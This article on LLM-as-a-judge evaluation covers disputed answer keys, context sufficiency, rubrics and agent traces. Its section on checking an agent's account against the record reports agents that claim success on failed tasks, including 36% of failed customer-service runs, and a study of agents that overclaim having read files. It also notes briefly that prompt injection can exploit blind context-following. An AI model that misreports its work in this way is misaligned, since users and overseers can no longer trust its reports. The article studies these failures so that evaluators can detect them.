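One reason for a judge to report when it disagrees with a reference answer is that answer keys can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A judge that follows such a key without reporting the problem marks correct responses as wrong. Incorrect references written by a model cause the same harm.

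A judge may also depart from the gold answer for safety reasons. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the gold answer is yes. The response follows a deliberately absurd passage and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That breaks the grading rule, since the response does say yes, but most developers would want to know about the dangerous advice. Sun and colleagues also warn that training models to follow their context blindly could make them more vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document.

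None of this justifies letting the judge change the score. Suppose a share *e* of the references are wrong, and the judge disputes a wrong reference with probability *h* and a right one with probability *f*. Replacing every disputed reference with the judge's own answer corrects at most *e* × *h* of the answer key and damages (1 − *e*) × *f* of it. If *h* is 60%, *f* is 10% and 16% of the references are wrong, as in the physics questions, the judge corrects up to 9.6% of the key and damages 8.4%. If only 2% are wrong, it corrects at most 1.2% and damages 9.8%.

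The same disputes are much more useful as a list for a person to check. Just over half of the disputed references are wrong in the first case, and about one in nine in the second. A reviewer who looked only at those would find 60% of the errors while reading 18% of the answer key in the first case and 11% in the second. These probabilities are invented, and *f* could be far higher on unfamiliar topics. In a test by Kochelka and colleagues, Kimi K3 labeled 44% of sentences written from true records as counterfactual, although some of those sentences did contain mistakes.

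### Recording the verdict and the objection separately

The two positions conflict only if the judge has a single output. A format with separate entries could record whether the response matches the reference, whether the judge marks the reference as disputed, and what answer the judge would give. If the reference and the response were both "Bing Russell", the judge would record a match, a dispute and "Shere Khan". Only the first entry would count towards the score. If a reviewer then corrected the reference, the developer could regrade every system's response to that question.

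In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on the reference alone wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore fairly reliable. The most suspicious case is a response that matches the judge's own answer but not the reference, so a reviewer should check those responses first.

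Giving judges an option in the prompt doesn't ensure that they use it. Shah and colleagues let their judges report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The option caused almost no false alarms, so including it does little harm. The test used only one wording, and another might work better.

Using two separate calls seems more promising. In the first, the judge decides only whether the response agrees with the reference. In the second, it sees the question and the reference and decides whether the reference is right. The second call doesn't depend on the response, so it needs to run only once per question. Lee and colleagues selected their plausible swaps with a similar direct question, and the judges could evidently say that a reference was wrong when asked.

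Splitting the task doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow the reference in the first call. Leaving the question out of that call might help, since Kumar and colleagues' judge raised far fewer false alarms without it. No one seems to have tried this with swapped references. The drawback is that without the question, a judge can't tell whether "San Francisco" is close enough to "San Francisco, California" or leaves out the part that the user wanted.

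## Scoring the retrieved documents and the gold answer themselves

A judge can score the gold answer instead of the response by checking whether the gold answer is correct. It can also score the context, which can be relevant (about the right topic), sufficient (enough to answer the question) or true. A context can have any of these properties without the others.

Databricks' *Answer and context relevance judges* includes a toy search step that returns a single document, "Python is a programming language," for the question "How do I use Python?" The document is true and on topic but doesn't explain how to use Python. The document that names George R. R. Martin as the author of Harry Potter answers its question but is false. A judge has to read different material to check whether a document answers the question than to check whether it is true.

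| Question about the context | What the judge reads besides the context | Python document | Martin document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it on the topic? | input | yes | yes |
| Does it contain an answer? | input | no | yes |
| Does it support the gold answer? | input, gold answer | no | no |
| Is it true? | an outside source, or the judge's parametric knowledge | yes | no |

A gold answer helps check a document's accuracy only on the point the question asks about. If the gold answer is J. K. Rowling, a document that names her but dates the first Harry Potter book to 1897 would support the gold answer and still be partly false.

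### Sufficiency with and without a gold answer

Earlier, the Martin document counted as insufficient because a reader couldn't get the answer "J. K. Rowling" from it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency without a gold answer. A context *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if there is some answer *A′* that is plausible given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The Martin document is sufficient by this definition. The researchers deliberately allowed this, because a running system has no gold answers and gold answers can be wrong. From here on, "sufficient" has their meaning.

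Under this definition, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Neither sentence is enough alone, so sufficiency has to be judged on the whole set of documents. Databricks' relevance judge gives each document a separate yes or no, and those verdicts can't show whether the documents are sufficient together. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* calls relevance alone "the wrong thing to measure". That is slightly overstated, because a sufficiency verdict on ten documents doesn't show which of them were useless.

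To test judges, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand. We can infer from the published precision and recall that 62 contexts were sufficient and 53 were not, and then work out each method's errors.

| Method | Reads the gold answer | Sufficient contexts recognised (of 62) | Insufficient contexts passed (of 53) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example in the prompt | no | 58 | 4 | 93.0% |
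| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | no | 54 | 7 | 87.0% |
| FLAMe, a fine-tuned 24B judge | no | 58 | 10 | 87.8% |
| TRUE-NLI, an 11B entailment model | yes | 45 | 3 | 82.6% |
| Search for the gold answer's text | yes | 47 | 7 | 80.9% |

With so few cases, the best judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. Still, a general-purpose model from 2024 did the task fairly well when given one worked example.

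The last two methods show what a gold answer contributes. TRUE-NLI checks whether the context entails the gold answer. If it does, the context must be sufficient, so the method rarely passes an insufficient one. But a sufficient context may not entail the gold answer, because it may support a different answer. For example, the documents may describe one person while the gold answer is about another with the same name. A plain text search for the gold answer, which needs no model, was right four times in five. Gemini judged without a gold answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would help a strong judge.

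When a gold answer is available, it makes sense to ask both whether a context contains an answer and whether it supports the gold answer. If it contains an answer but doesn't support the gold one, then the document or the gold answer is wrong, or the question has more than one reading. A relevance score wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

### Model-made relevance judgments

Search researchers have far more experience with relevance. For decades, they have scored search systems against human labels of how relevant documents are to queries. Brehme and colleagues note in their survey that when the set of labels is fixed, a system gets no credit for finding a good document that nobody labelled. A judge model can label any document on demand.

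The largest recent test comes from TREC, the yearly search evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic labels with those of NIST's assessors on 22 long requests, such as one about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. The assessors scored each passage from 0 to 4, mainly by how many parts of the request it covered. The best automatic run, which used gpt-oss-120b, matched the assessors' labels 34% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. Raw agreement is a poor guide on this scale, because another run matched 32% of the labels with a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance.

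Model-made labels nevertheless ranked the search systems much as the human labels did. Both sets of labels put the same two systems first and second and the same one last, although the system that ranked fourth under the human labels fell to eighth under the model's. Errors on single passages affect a ranking less because they partly average out, and because a judge that overrates every system's results doesn't change their order. The match was weaker on individual requests. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier large study, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites rank correlations of 0.8 and higher for whole systems.

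This success doesn't carry over to a judge that scores the context of a single evaluation record, where the individual label matters. In *TRUE* (2025), kappa ranged from about 0.20 to 0.45 and was highest when the four grades were merged into two.

Judges also tend to grade too high, at least when they are small models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two older TREC collections. On a four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors did, and 5% to 12% lower. Most of the inflation was mild, with irrelevant passages receiving a middling grade instead of the lowest, probably because the models mistook a shared topic for useful content.

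The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. On the 2019 collection, Qwen-3-8B gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it did so wrongly. Shortening a passage lowered its grade, even when a second model had confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. Pairwise judging was more reliable after excluding pairs on which the models reversed their choice when the order changed. These made up 24% to 45% of pairs, and the models were right on 85% to 93% of the rest.

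Errors in relevance labels can also lead to errors in response scores. In one of TREC's methods for grading full answers, models extract essential facts from the documents labelled relevant, then check which of those facts each answer contains. The resulting scores agreed less with fully manual grading when models had also made the relevance labels.

Another problem arises when language models both rank the retrieved documents and judge the results. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites two studies in which judge models favored search systems that rank documents with a language model. One of them found no general bias towards AI-written text, so the preference seems to be for the ranking method rather than the writing style. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) lists this circularity among the known limits of such judges, along with the risk that developers will tune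 systems to score well with them.

### Locating a fault

Separate scores for sufficiency, faithfulness and correctness can show which part of a system failed. The table lists the eight combinations, using records from earlier sections. For the question about the lakes in New Hampshire, suppose the gold answer is 6 feet. A response that declines to answer counts as faithful but incorrect.

| Sufficient | Faithful | Correct | Worked case | Likely fault |
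|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The document and the response both name Rowling | None visible |
| yes | yes | no | The document and the response both name Martin | A false document or a wrong gold answer |
| yes | no | yes | The document names Martin, and the response names Rowling | The answering model set its document aside, which hid a false document |
| yes | no | no | The dates put the Star Wars book first, and the response is "Movie first" | The answering model misread good documents |
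| no | yes | yes | One document names Martin, another names Rowling, and the response names Rowling | The search returned conflicting documents |
| no | yes | no | The documents lack the lakes' elevations, and the response declines to answer | The search; the answering model did its job |
| no | no | yes | The elevations are missing, and the response is "6 feet" | The search; a guess or a memory concealed it |
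| no | no | no | The elevations are missing, and the response is "9 feet" | The search, and the answering model should have declined |

A correct but unfaithful response to a sufficient context may mean that a document is false, or that the response added a claim from memory. For example, a true document may name Rowling, and the response may name her and add her birth year. Checking whether the context supports the gold answer distinguishes the two cases. The row for an insufficient context and a response that is both faithful and correct should be nearly empty, because documents that support every claim in a correct answer normally contain that answer. Unless the documents conflict, a record in this row suggests that one of the verdicts is wrong.

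The "6 feet" row matters most in practice, because a team that measures only correctness would count its records as successes. Such records were common in Joren and colleagues' experiments, where leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. The researchers think the models mostly knew these answers from training, but some questions were easy to guess. A guess has an even chance of being right when the question is yes-or-no or asks which of two bands has more members. In other cases the documents supplied one missing fact and the model knew the rest, and in some the judge had mislabelled the context as insufficient.

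Scores from TREC show why faithfulness isn't enough on its own either. In the part of the track where every system received the same documents, the system with the best-supported sentences scored 0.84 out of 1 for support but covered only 6% of the essential facts. Another scored 0.48 for support and covered 29%. Since the documents were the same, both weaknesses came from how the systems used them. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026) left context relevance out of its comparison of small answering models because they all had the same documents, so the score could not distinguish between them.

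The table assumes that all three verdicts are right. If each judge were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right on only 73% of records. Out of 1,000 faultless records, 81 would fall in the row for a false document or a wrong gold answer. Counts over many records are more useful than any single diagnosis, if the developer corrects them for the judges' error rates. Even with good labels, Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause of many wrong answers given with sufficient context.

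### What a judge can check in a gold answer

The simplest check on a gold answer is whether it follows from the question. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a cybersecurity question that asks for the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer key gives 60 bytes, but the sum is 52. A judge needs only the question and the definition of total length to catch the error.

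Other checks need a source document. One true-or-false question asks whether a software flaw could let an attacker run code remotely. The keyed answer is "true," but the official record of the flaw contains no evidence of this. A judge can also use a source to check whether the key is complete. For one multiple-answer question about web requests, the key lists two options but omits at least one other that the security guidance supports. A grader that requires an exact match would fail a more complete response.

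Checking whether a gold answer is outdated is harder, because the judge needs to know when it was written and needs a current source to see what has changed since.

Sometimes a source supports more than one answer. For another flaw, the official record has severity assessments from two bodies. One rates the threat to confidentiality and integrity as high, and the other rates it as none. The key follows the first, but the judge model marked it wrong because the description of the flaw mentions only a loss of service. That reading is reasonable, but the key also matches an official assessment, so a label for keys with an equally defensible alternative would be more accurate than "wrong".

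### How many wrong keys the audits found

Models now audit answer keys on a large scale. Berriche and colleagues started with ten models' answers to 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged 1,140 questions where at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same option and the key gave another. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources. It found 238 questions where the key was wrong and the models' answer was right, 16 where both were wrong, and 653 (65%) where the key was right. The remaining 91 were uncertain.

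Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions. They confirmed 46, found two errors, and could not settle the other two from the evidence. The second step was therefore fairly reliable, but the first would have done more harm than good on its own. Replacing the key whenever most models disagreed with it would have damaged more than two correct keys for each wrong one repaired. The 254 wrong keys are 0.5% of all the questions, which is roughly a minimum because nobody checked the questions that weren't flagged.

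*From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of 612 medical questions by Claude Opus 5.5. Four leading models had disagreed on 445 of them, all twelve tested models had missed 107, and the other 60 were drawn at random from those that all twelve had answered correctly. The auditor chose its own answer to each question before rating the gold answer. It flagged 136 questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the gold answer, still rejected it in 125 of them (92%). These rejections include ambiguous questions, outdated gold answers and gold answers with an equally good alternative. The paper describes the audit as model-based, so the 92% measures agreement between reviewers, not confirmation by doctors.

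In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major defects in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. These defects include unclear instructions, broken software environments and graders that reject valid solutions, so 25.7% is not the rate of wrong answer keys. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partly correct ones. To see what such an audit misses, the researchers compared findings from an earlier version of the agent with repairs that one benchmark's maintainers had made independently. The agent had found 14 of the 21 defects, or 17 counting partial matches.

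*Jais 3* (2026) reports that three frontier models reviewed every Arabic benchmark item that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. In about half of the items removed, at least two of the three reviewers identified the gold answer as the problem. The paper also cites an audit of fourteen Arabic benchmarks in which native speakers reviewed what the models had flagged. That audit removed at most 3.1% of the items in any one benchmark. The rates in these audits differ so much partly because they use different denominators: all items, all tasks with any defect, or only the items that models had already disputed.

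### Auditors that share the models' mistakes

A judge that corrects an answer key changes the scores of models similar to itself. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 checked the flags and was also one of the ten models whose answers had raised them.

Most audits start from questions where models disagree with the key, which introduces a bias. If a key is wrong and the models make the same mistake, they appear to be right and the audit misses the error, a gap that *Jais 3* acknowledges. Corrections therefore tend to raise scores and seldom lower them.

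Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. The models answer 40 of those 50 correctly, but the key marks those answers wrong. On the other 10, they make the same mistake as the key. They also share a mistaken belief about 60 questions where the key is right, and they answer the remaining 890 correctly. Their true accuracy is 93%, but they score 90% against the keys. An auditor then examines the 100 questions where the models disagree with the key. The auditor corrects the 40 wrong keys, but shares some of the models' mistaken beliefs and so also changes 20 correct keys. The models now score 96%, which is 3 points too high instead of 3 points too low. Deleting the 60 questions whose keys the auditor changed would instead give 95.7%.

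In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer on 94 of the questions that every model missed. The auditors rejected the key in 59 of these, and in 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer. The keys may well have been wrong, but the figures would look the same if all of these models had learned the same mistake.

The medical audit's design reduces some risks. The auditor never saw the models' answers, so their agreement couldn't influence it directly. The audit also included questions that every model had solved, so it could find keys that were wrong in the models' favor. Neither precaution helps when the auditor makes the same mistake as the models. Telling the second reviewer to defend the key made little difference, since it upheld only 11 of 136 keys.

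The damage may be smaller for rankings than for absolute scores. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the order unchanged, except for breaking a tie between two DeepSeek models. A comparison between similar models can still hold after such a change, but a claim that models have overtaken doctors on the test is less reliable, because the doctors don't share the auditor's training.

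Evidence from outside the models is the better remedy. The cybersecurity audit's checker had to cite authoritative sources and could answer "uncertain", and people then checked a sample of its decisions. Test builders can also avoid taking gold answers from a model's free text. In *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a test of office agents, each gold answer comes from a database query, an exact passage in a document or a structure in a graph of linked records. A program can rerun the query or find the passage again without using a model. Three people also reviewed 200 of the items and, by majority vote, found every gold answer correct. Gold answers of this kind work only for questions whose answers a program can look up or compute, so a medical answer key would still need a doctor.

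## Rubrics, user background, conversations and tool records as further fields

Doctors can list what a good answer to a medical question should include and avoid, instead of writing a single gold answer. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses such lists, and 262 physicians helped build it, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The judge decides whether the response meets each one, and a program adds up the points.

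A general rubric, such as a description of what earns a 4 for clarity, is part of the judge's instructions and stays the same for every record. A case-specific rubric changes with the question, so it works as an evidence field, much like a gold answer.

### Turning a gold answer into a rubric

*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a support case about a failed firmware update. According to the help article, the customer must install software version 2.14 before the firmware patch. A gold answer might be "Check your software version, upgrade to 2.14 if it is older, then apply the patch." We could turn that answer into the following rubric, with invented points.

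| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names version 2.14 as a requirement | +5 |
| Puts the upgrade before the patch | +5 |
| Tells the customer to check the current version | +2 |
| Tells the customer to apply the patch straight away | −8 |

The judge now makes four small decisions instead of one large comparison, and a developer can see which of them went wrong. But only the first three criteria come from the gold answer, which doesn't show what to avoid. Someone has to think of the likely mistakes and decide how much each criterion is worth, which is a large part of the work. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's method to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 30% of its 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

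The rubric also loses information. Suppose a response tells the customer to check the version, upgrade to 2.14, erase all settings and then apply the patch. It earns all 12 points because the rubric doesn't list erasing the settings as an error. A judge given the gold answer could at least notice the extra step. Conversely, a response that recommends one installer for both the upgrade and the patch might solve the problem but still lose points for the order.

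A model can write the rubric, but experts seem to write much better ones. On RubricBench, replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Rubrics are also harder to write when there is no good answer to start from. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) studied virtual try-on, where a model generates a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment and no ideal picture exists. Training worked better when the reward came from a judge listing the errors in each picture than when it came from a judge writing and applying a rubric.

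### How closely judges agree with doctors

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades for testing judges. Judges are usually scored by macro-F1 over the verdicts "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original judge, scores about 0.71. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for the newer open-weight model Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians when each is compared with the others. These judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

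It is unclear why the physicians disagree so much. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), about 82% of the variation in their grades remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the unexplained variation may be inconsistency in a physician's own grading rather than a difference of opinion.

A more serious gap for anyone using case-specific rubrics is that the test covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, such as general standards for a good medical response. In the study of Google's summaries, 85% of the criteria applied to a single conversation. Good agreement on the shared criteria may not carry over to the conversation-specific ones. Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma was stricter on the shared criteria and more lenient on the specific ones, so no single correction would make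 the two judges' scores comparable.

### User background

The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking. A response about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found many similar queries among 3,580 from five datasets used to test language models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more information.

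For each of these queries, the researchers had models write about nine follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." They call this context, but it describes the user, so it is a different field from retrieved documents. Judges then compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw this background. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both did.

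The table shows the percentage of queries on which each model won. The rest were ties.

| Who judged | Who saw the background | GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama-3.1-405B | Gemma-2-27B v. Jamba-1.5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | nobody | 39–53 | 47–47 | 55–39 |
| Models | judges | 54–46 | 45–55 | 47–53 |
| Models | judges and answering models | 68–32 | 75–24 | 64–36 |
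| People | nobody | 40–49 | 59–38 | 39–54 |
| People | judges | 41–51 | 46–36 | 37–50 |
| People | judges and answering models | 53–33 | 56–24 | 49–34 |

The second condition isolates the effect on the judge, because the responses did not change. The model judges' preference switched from Gemini to GPT-4o in one pair and from Gemma to Jamba in another, and went from a near tie to favoring Llama in the third. People's favorite stayed the same in all three pairs, so in two of them the extra field moved the model judges away from people's preferences. The human results are rough, since people judged only 100 queries per pair, but they don't suggest that the model judges' new preferences were better.

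Malaviya and colleagues think model judges check each stated requirement and so exaggerate small differences. The tie rates fit this explanation. With the background, the model judges declared a tie in less than 1% of cases, while human ties became more common in two of the three pairs.

Adding the user's background raised agreement among the model judges by 3 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people also rose in every comparison, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Both groups mentioned style, length and other surface features less often when they explained their choices. This is a benefit if the background is true, but here it was invented, so the judges could only determine which response suited the invented user.

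### Earlier turns of a conversation

Suppose the customer with the firmware problem writes "Done. What now?" Telling them to apply the patch is right if they have just upgraded to version 2.14, but wrong if they have only restarted the device. A judge given only the last message and the help article can't determine which step the customer has completed. Such messages are common in customer support, and the short queries in Chhabra and colleagues' data average 3.5 words.

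The judge, a GPT-4 model, therefore reads the conversation so far and the support case's subject and description, as well as the retrieved documents and the response. It gives eight scores from 0 to 1. Some cover familiar properties, such as whether the documents support the response. Others depend on the case: whether the response identifies the right problem, preserves error codes and version numbers, and follows the required order without repeating steps the customer has tried.

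The Dell researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with Llama-3.3-70B on real support cases. For the longer queries, RAGAS-style metrics gave Llama the higher faithfulness score (0.81 to 0.60) and gpt-oss the higher relevance score (0.83 to 0.73), so they didn't show which model was better overall. The case-aware judge gave gpt-oss the higher score on all eight measures, including faithfulness, and overall (0.81 to 0.71).

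The history may not explain the difference, because the case-aware judge also had a different prompt and different criteria, and the study did not run it without the history. Both systems used the same retrieval pipeline and conversation histories, so their documents should have received the same scores, but they scored 0.74 for sufficiency with gpt-oss and 0.65 with Llama. The judge produced all eight scores in one call, and scoring the response in the same call probably influenced the document scores. Scoring the documents in separate calls that leave out the response would avoid this.

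Two experts checked 60 of the judge's assessments and agreed with 84% of its verdicts on whether the response suited the case, 88% on unsupported claims and 91% on identifiers. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because identifiers were rarely wrong, so a judge that passed every response might do nearly as well.

Evaluation software can also drop the conversation history by accident. HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with a model. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reference code gave the tested model only the user's last message, although the rubrics depend on the earlier ones. A model could then lose points for not using information it never received.

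### Checking an agent's account against the record

An agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The record of its steps, including each call and its result, is called a trace or trajectory. If the agent tells a customer that it has refunded $245, the judge should check the trace for a successful refund of that amount.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much the trace helps by taking correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserting one error into each. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 correct ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed the same. For instance, the agent might issue the right refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

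A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply could not distinguish these 200 faulty runs from correct ones. When it saw the full trace and was told to check each step, it flagged all 200 and none of the correct runs. When it saw the full trace but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

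Even the step-checking judge was poor at comparing the reply with the trace. It caught only 18% of cases in which Mohammadi had added an invented promise to the reply. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge flagged every correct run, so the trace is of little use to a judge that can't interpret it.

Real agents often claim success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that the agent had claimed success in 36% of them. Advani then tested how well five judges could distinguish such runs from real successes. The best AUROC was 0.64, which means a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%.

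The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was removed; with the message, it scored 0.58. The judges seem to have treated a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. Giving them the full task specification did not help. A simple word-frequency classifier reached about 0.83 on new tasks but only about 0.69 when it moved between airline and retail cases, so it needs examples from each setting.

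Judges make similar mistakes when they score agents that use websites. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains expert labels for 1,302 runs by such agents. None of the 12 judges tested reached 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. In one of these failed runs, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. The fixed rules that the benchmarks normally use were more precise, at 84%, but they recognised only 56% of the successful runs, partly because they rejected correct answers that contained extra words.

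### Finding the faulty step in a long trace

A developer who wants to fix an agent also needs to know where it went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent traces in which people marked 841 errors. The traces from research questions (GAIA) average about 287,000 tokens, and those from software repairs (SWE-bench) average about 617,000. The longest has 7.5 million, so some traces don't fit into a judge's input.

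Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer judges in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. The table gives the percentage of reported errors that were in the right step and the percentage that also had the right type.

| Judge | What it reads at once | GAIA: step | GAIA: step and type | SWE-bench: step | SWE-bench: step and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 test) | whole trace | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
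| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | whole trace | 33.6 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole trace | 25.9 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | whole trace | 29.2 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | mostly single steps | 82.3 | 61.6 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

The newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they read the whole trace. GPT-5.4 did much better when it assessed the steps separately, with additional checks on the whole run for problems such as repeated searches. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their measure doesn't penalise a judge for errors it fails to report. About 29% of steps contain an error, so a judge that reported steps at random would score about 29% for location. By that standard, the whole-trace scores are very poor and the scores in the 80s are well above chance.

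### Gold tool calls and smaller records

A trace can have its own gold answer, the calls the agent should have made. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely six judges' scores for tool calls agreed with those of a program that knew the gold calls. On hard requests, judges that did not see the gold calls mostly reached 77% to 82% agreement, regardless of their size. Seeing the gold calls helped some judges but lowered average agreement by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

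The researchers think these two judges follow the gold calls too rigidly and reject other valid sequences, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this explanation. On one set of hard requests, Gemini scored 84.6% without gold calls, 78.9% with them, and 78.9% again when the gold calls came from an unrelated request. If it had followed the unrelated calls rigidly, it would have rejected nearly everything and scored far lower. Gemini seems to have reacted to the different prompt and largely ignored the calls in it.

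When a program can extract the relevant facts, the judge may not need the trace. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents falsely claim to have read all the files they received. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the agent's final report and facts about which files the agent opened, but not the transcript. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, divides the work similarly for agents that handle health records. Programs check whether the agent changed the record correctly, a rubric covers the agent's reasoning and documentation, and a run must pass both. For the customer's refund, a program could look up the payment and leave the judge to decide whether the reply describes it accurately.

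## Training data in which any field can be the one scored

If the response is the target in every training example, a judge can do well in training without learning to identify which field the criterion names. It can score whichever text reads like a model's answer, which only causes problems when someone asks it to score the context or the gold answer. Deshpande and colleagues tried to avoid this with GLIDER, the small judge from the Harry Potter example. They gave the fields in its training data random names and let any of them be the target, so that the model would not overfit to one field.

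Patronus AI (2024) launched GLIDER that December as the smallest open-source judge to beat GPT-4o-mini. The company offered it on its evaluation platform, and Deshpande and colleagues released the weights under a licence that bars commercial use. A month later, *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reported better overall results than the best earlier small judges, using a model about twice GLIDER's size. Patronus AI has since moved from evaluating models on fixed datasets to improving agents, and now builds replicas of websites and company systems where agents can practise (Dina, 2026, *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents*). By June 2026 it had retired the evaluation platform, and GLIDER with it. Mozilla.ai includes the model in its library of guardrails, which are checks on the text going into or out of an AI system.

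The GLIDER paper prints the code that generated its training data, so we can work out what the model was trained to score.

### One draw from the generator

The code makes a series of random choices and puts them into a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B, which writes the rest of the example. The last column of the table shows a made-up example of these choices.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
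| Metric | 183, such as fluency or fairness | completeness |
| Domain | 685, from art to plasma physics | dentistry |
| Kind of text | prose or code | prose |
| Length in tokens | 50, 200, 500, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 10,000 | 200 |
| Scale | 0–1, 1–3 or 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Right score | any score on the scale | 1 |
| Tag names | one of 15 for each of the four fields | EXPECTED REPLY, PATIENT QUESTION, CLINIC NOTES, BOT REPLY |
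| Fields in the record | one of 15 combinations | gold answer, input and context |
| Target | part of that combination | context |

Llama then writes a criterion of at most two short sentences, which must use the tags and not be vague. It also writes a rubric, the text of each field, and a reason for the score. Finally, it writes a wrong score with a wrong reason. In the dentistry example, the question might be how long the clinic keeps X-rays, and the gold answer might be "seven years". The notes would describe how the clinic takes X-rays but not how long it keeps them. The correct completeness score for the notes is 1, but the wrong score might be 3, with the reason that the notes describe X-rays in detail.

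The designer chooses each score before Llama writes the text to match it, so labeling takes little work and the designer controls how often each score appears. But the label is wrong whenever the text doesn't merit that score.

The published code also doesn't match the metric to the target. For example, the paper defines one metric, loyalty, as users' tendency to keep choosing a model over its alternatives, measured by long-term usage. A draw could pair this metric with a gold answer about plasma physics, and Llama would have to interpret the combination.

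The random choice of target affects only the pointwise examples, because the prompt for pairwise examples always asks for a criterion that compares two model outputs.

### How often each field was the target

The gold answer, input, context and response can form 15 non-empty combinations, and the code picks one at random. It stores the combination as a phrase that lists the fields in that order. To choose the target, it splits the phrase at the word "and" and picks one of the pieces.

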